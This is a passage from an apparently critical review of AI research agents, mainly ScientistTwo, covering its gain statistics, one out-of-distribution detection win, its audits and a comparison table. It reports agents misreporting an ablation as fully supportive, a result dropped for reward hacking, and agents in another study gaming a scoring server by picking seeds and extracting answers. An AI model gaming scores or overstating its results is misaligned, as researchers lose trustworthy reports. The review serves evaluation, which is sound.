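The 25.2% is a poor summary of the gains. It covers only the successes, and counting the 21 failures as zero lowers it to about 20%. It also mixes very different kinds of measures, because the gains come from the generated papers' main tables. Nam and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash read them ten times and averaged the answers. The mean gain is also unstable. On the five ICLR papers, a version of the system with a different coding agent succeeded three times instead of four, yet its mean gain was 16.7%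 instead of 3.8%.

Some of the wins are small or mixed. In time-series forecasting, the new method reduced the average squared error by 2.5%, but did slightly worse than the human method on one of the seven datasets. In a task where a model must forget specific information, the overall score rose by 30%, from 0.705 to 0.916, but one component of that score, where lower is better, rose from 0.004 to 0.071. Both results still count as wins, and probably should.

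### One of the 86 wins

Nam and colleagues publish most of the records for one win, which allow a closer look. The task is to recognise pictures that belong to none of the classes a model has learned. The human method is called X-Maha, and ScientistTwo named its own method Procrustes-DS:

| Method | Chance of telling a familiar picture from a foreign one | Foreign pictures let through |
|---|---|---|
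| X-Maha, as published | 99.30% | 3.76% |
| X-Maha, re-run by the agent | 99.16% | 4.17% |
| Procrustes-DS | 99.56% | 2.17% |

The agent's method beats both the published number and the re-run, which is a good sign. The gain over the published number is 0.3% on the first measure and 42% on the second, so the choice of measure could greatly change an average like the 25.2%. Both methods have perfect scores on three of the six sets of foreign pictures. Most of the gain comes from one set, CIFAR-10, where the share of pictures let through fell from 19.5% to 12.6%.

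The agent also saw these results during development. After an earlier version did badly on CIFAR-10, the agent redesigned it and reported the new version's score on the same pictures. The comparison used a single seed. A gain of this size on CIFAR-10 may well be real, but the obvious test would be to repeat the comparison with new seeds and a new set of foreign pictures.

The final method uses neither of the techniques it is named after. The agent had planned to align the network's layers with Procrustes transport and combine the evidence with Dempster-Shafer theory. It replaced both because the first added 0.01 points and the second was equivalent to plain addition. The written description matches the code, so the change is not the kind of silent substitution that Yu and colleagues found, but a reader who knows only the name would credit the wrong techniques.

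The agent misread the ablation when it reported that every component contributes. Adding the first two parts of the new method raised the average share of foreign pictures let through from 4.17% to 4.28% and then 4.48%, although they helped a lot on CIFAR-10. The third part brought the average down to 2.17%. A separate test shows that the new layer weights account for only 0.29 points of the improvement, and the rest would have come with X-Maha's old weights.

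### What the audits covered

Nam and colleagues report that all 49 of the wins on ICML papers passed an audit with four parts:

- Running the code again produces the reported scores.
- The code breaks no rules of the task.
- The references in the paper exist.
- The description of the method matches the code.

They removed a fiftieth result, which had failed because of reward hacking. These checks are useful, but in the X-Maha case the auditing agent noted that it had checked only the new method and not the baseline. Such an audit can't show whether someone ran the human method badly. The agent also reran the same program with the same seed, so the identical scores rule out invented numbers but not luck.

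The audit isn't independent either. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues) introduced it alongside an earlier system from the same part of Google, and four of the seven people behind ScientistTwo also worked on that system.

Nam and colleagues counted an idea only if an ablation showed that it caused the gain, which few other evaluations require. For a paper on medical time series, the system found a variant that beat the human method on five of six measures, but rejected it because the gain came from general training techniques that would help almost any model. AutoSOTA, a rival system that only has to raise a score, counted a similar change to the same method as a success. If the rule works as described, the 86 wins include fewer cases of mere tuning than the one-sided budget would suggest. However, a language model applies the rule, and the X-Maha report shows that an agent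 can interpret an ablation too favorably.

The reviews in the study don't replace an independent run of the code, because the reviewers judged manuscripts, and a manuscript can be convincing even if its baseline was weak. Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 of the generated papers with accepted human ones and rated them equal overall. They preferred the agents' choice of baselines and benchmarks but slightly preferred the humans' methods. An automated reviewer from Stanford, which played no part in developing the system, gave the papers based on ICML spotlights 5.7 out of 10 and the spotlights themselves 6.1.

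*Scientist World* (2026) makes ScientistTwo's 80% success rate unsurprising for current agents, as long as any margin counts as a win. In that study, agents tried to beat reproduced versions of published methods, and evaluators scored them on test data the agents never saw. The agents won in 84% of runs when asked to improve the method and in 74% when asked to design a new one. A gain during development turned into a loss on the hidden data in only 8% and 5% of runs, respectively. This evidence comes from other agents and other tasks, so it can't confirm any of the 86 results.

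To judge whether an idea is new, ScientistTwo retrieves two papers through Google Search and has a model score the idea's novelty. Two papers are far too few for that. Some of the accepted methods add new components instead of changing settings, but that alone doesn't make them new to the literature.

Nam and colleagues call their system an autonomous scientific pioneer. In their limitations section, they concede that it doesn't consistently reach the level of spotlight papers and that future systems should go beyond "local algorithmic refinements", a phrase that describes the published examples better than "pioneer" does.

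### Verdicts by step

A verdict of "open" means that the published evidence doesn't settle the point.

| Step | Weak supervision, Wen and colleagues | Ten failures, Chen and colleagues | ScientistTwo, Nam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Passes: four published methods, run on the same models and data | Partly passes: 30 researchers' ideas, for seven of the ten failures | Partly passes: re-run on a small part of the benchmark, mostly copied for the rest |
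| Equal tuning | Fails: two people for a week against 800 agent-hours | Fails: no revision against about 150 scored methods | Fails: no comparable search for the human methods |
| Reference code | Open: the code is public, but there is no comparison with the methods' original results | Open: the researchers had no chance to debug their ideas | Open: the audit in the published example left out the baseline |
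| Score | Passes: one scale with fixed ends | Partly passes: same scale for all, but one benchmark without a gain makes the whole score zero | Fails: an average of unlike measures, over successes only |
| Chance | Passes for a large gain, but the exact 0.97 is probably too high | Passes for the remedies; open for the lead over people | Open: one seed in the published example, chosen after seeing test results |
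| Rules | Fails: agents picked seeds and extracted answers through the scoring server | Passes: cheating in 2.4% of runs, none of it in the reported methods | Passes the developers' own audit for 49 wins; open for the other 37 |
| Cause | Open: no published breakdown of the best method | Open: no breakdown of the winning methods that would explain the lead over people | Partly passes: every accepted idea needs an ablation, but a model interprets it |
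| Transfer | Mixed: strong in mathematics, weaker in coding, and no clear gain in production from a different method | Passes against untrained models; open against the researchers' ideas | Open: full benchmarks, but the system also used them to choose its methods |
| Novelty | Open: mostly known ingredients, and no literature search | Fails: mostly published techniques | Open: two search results per idea |
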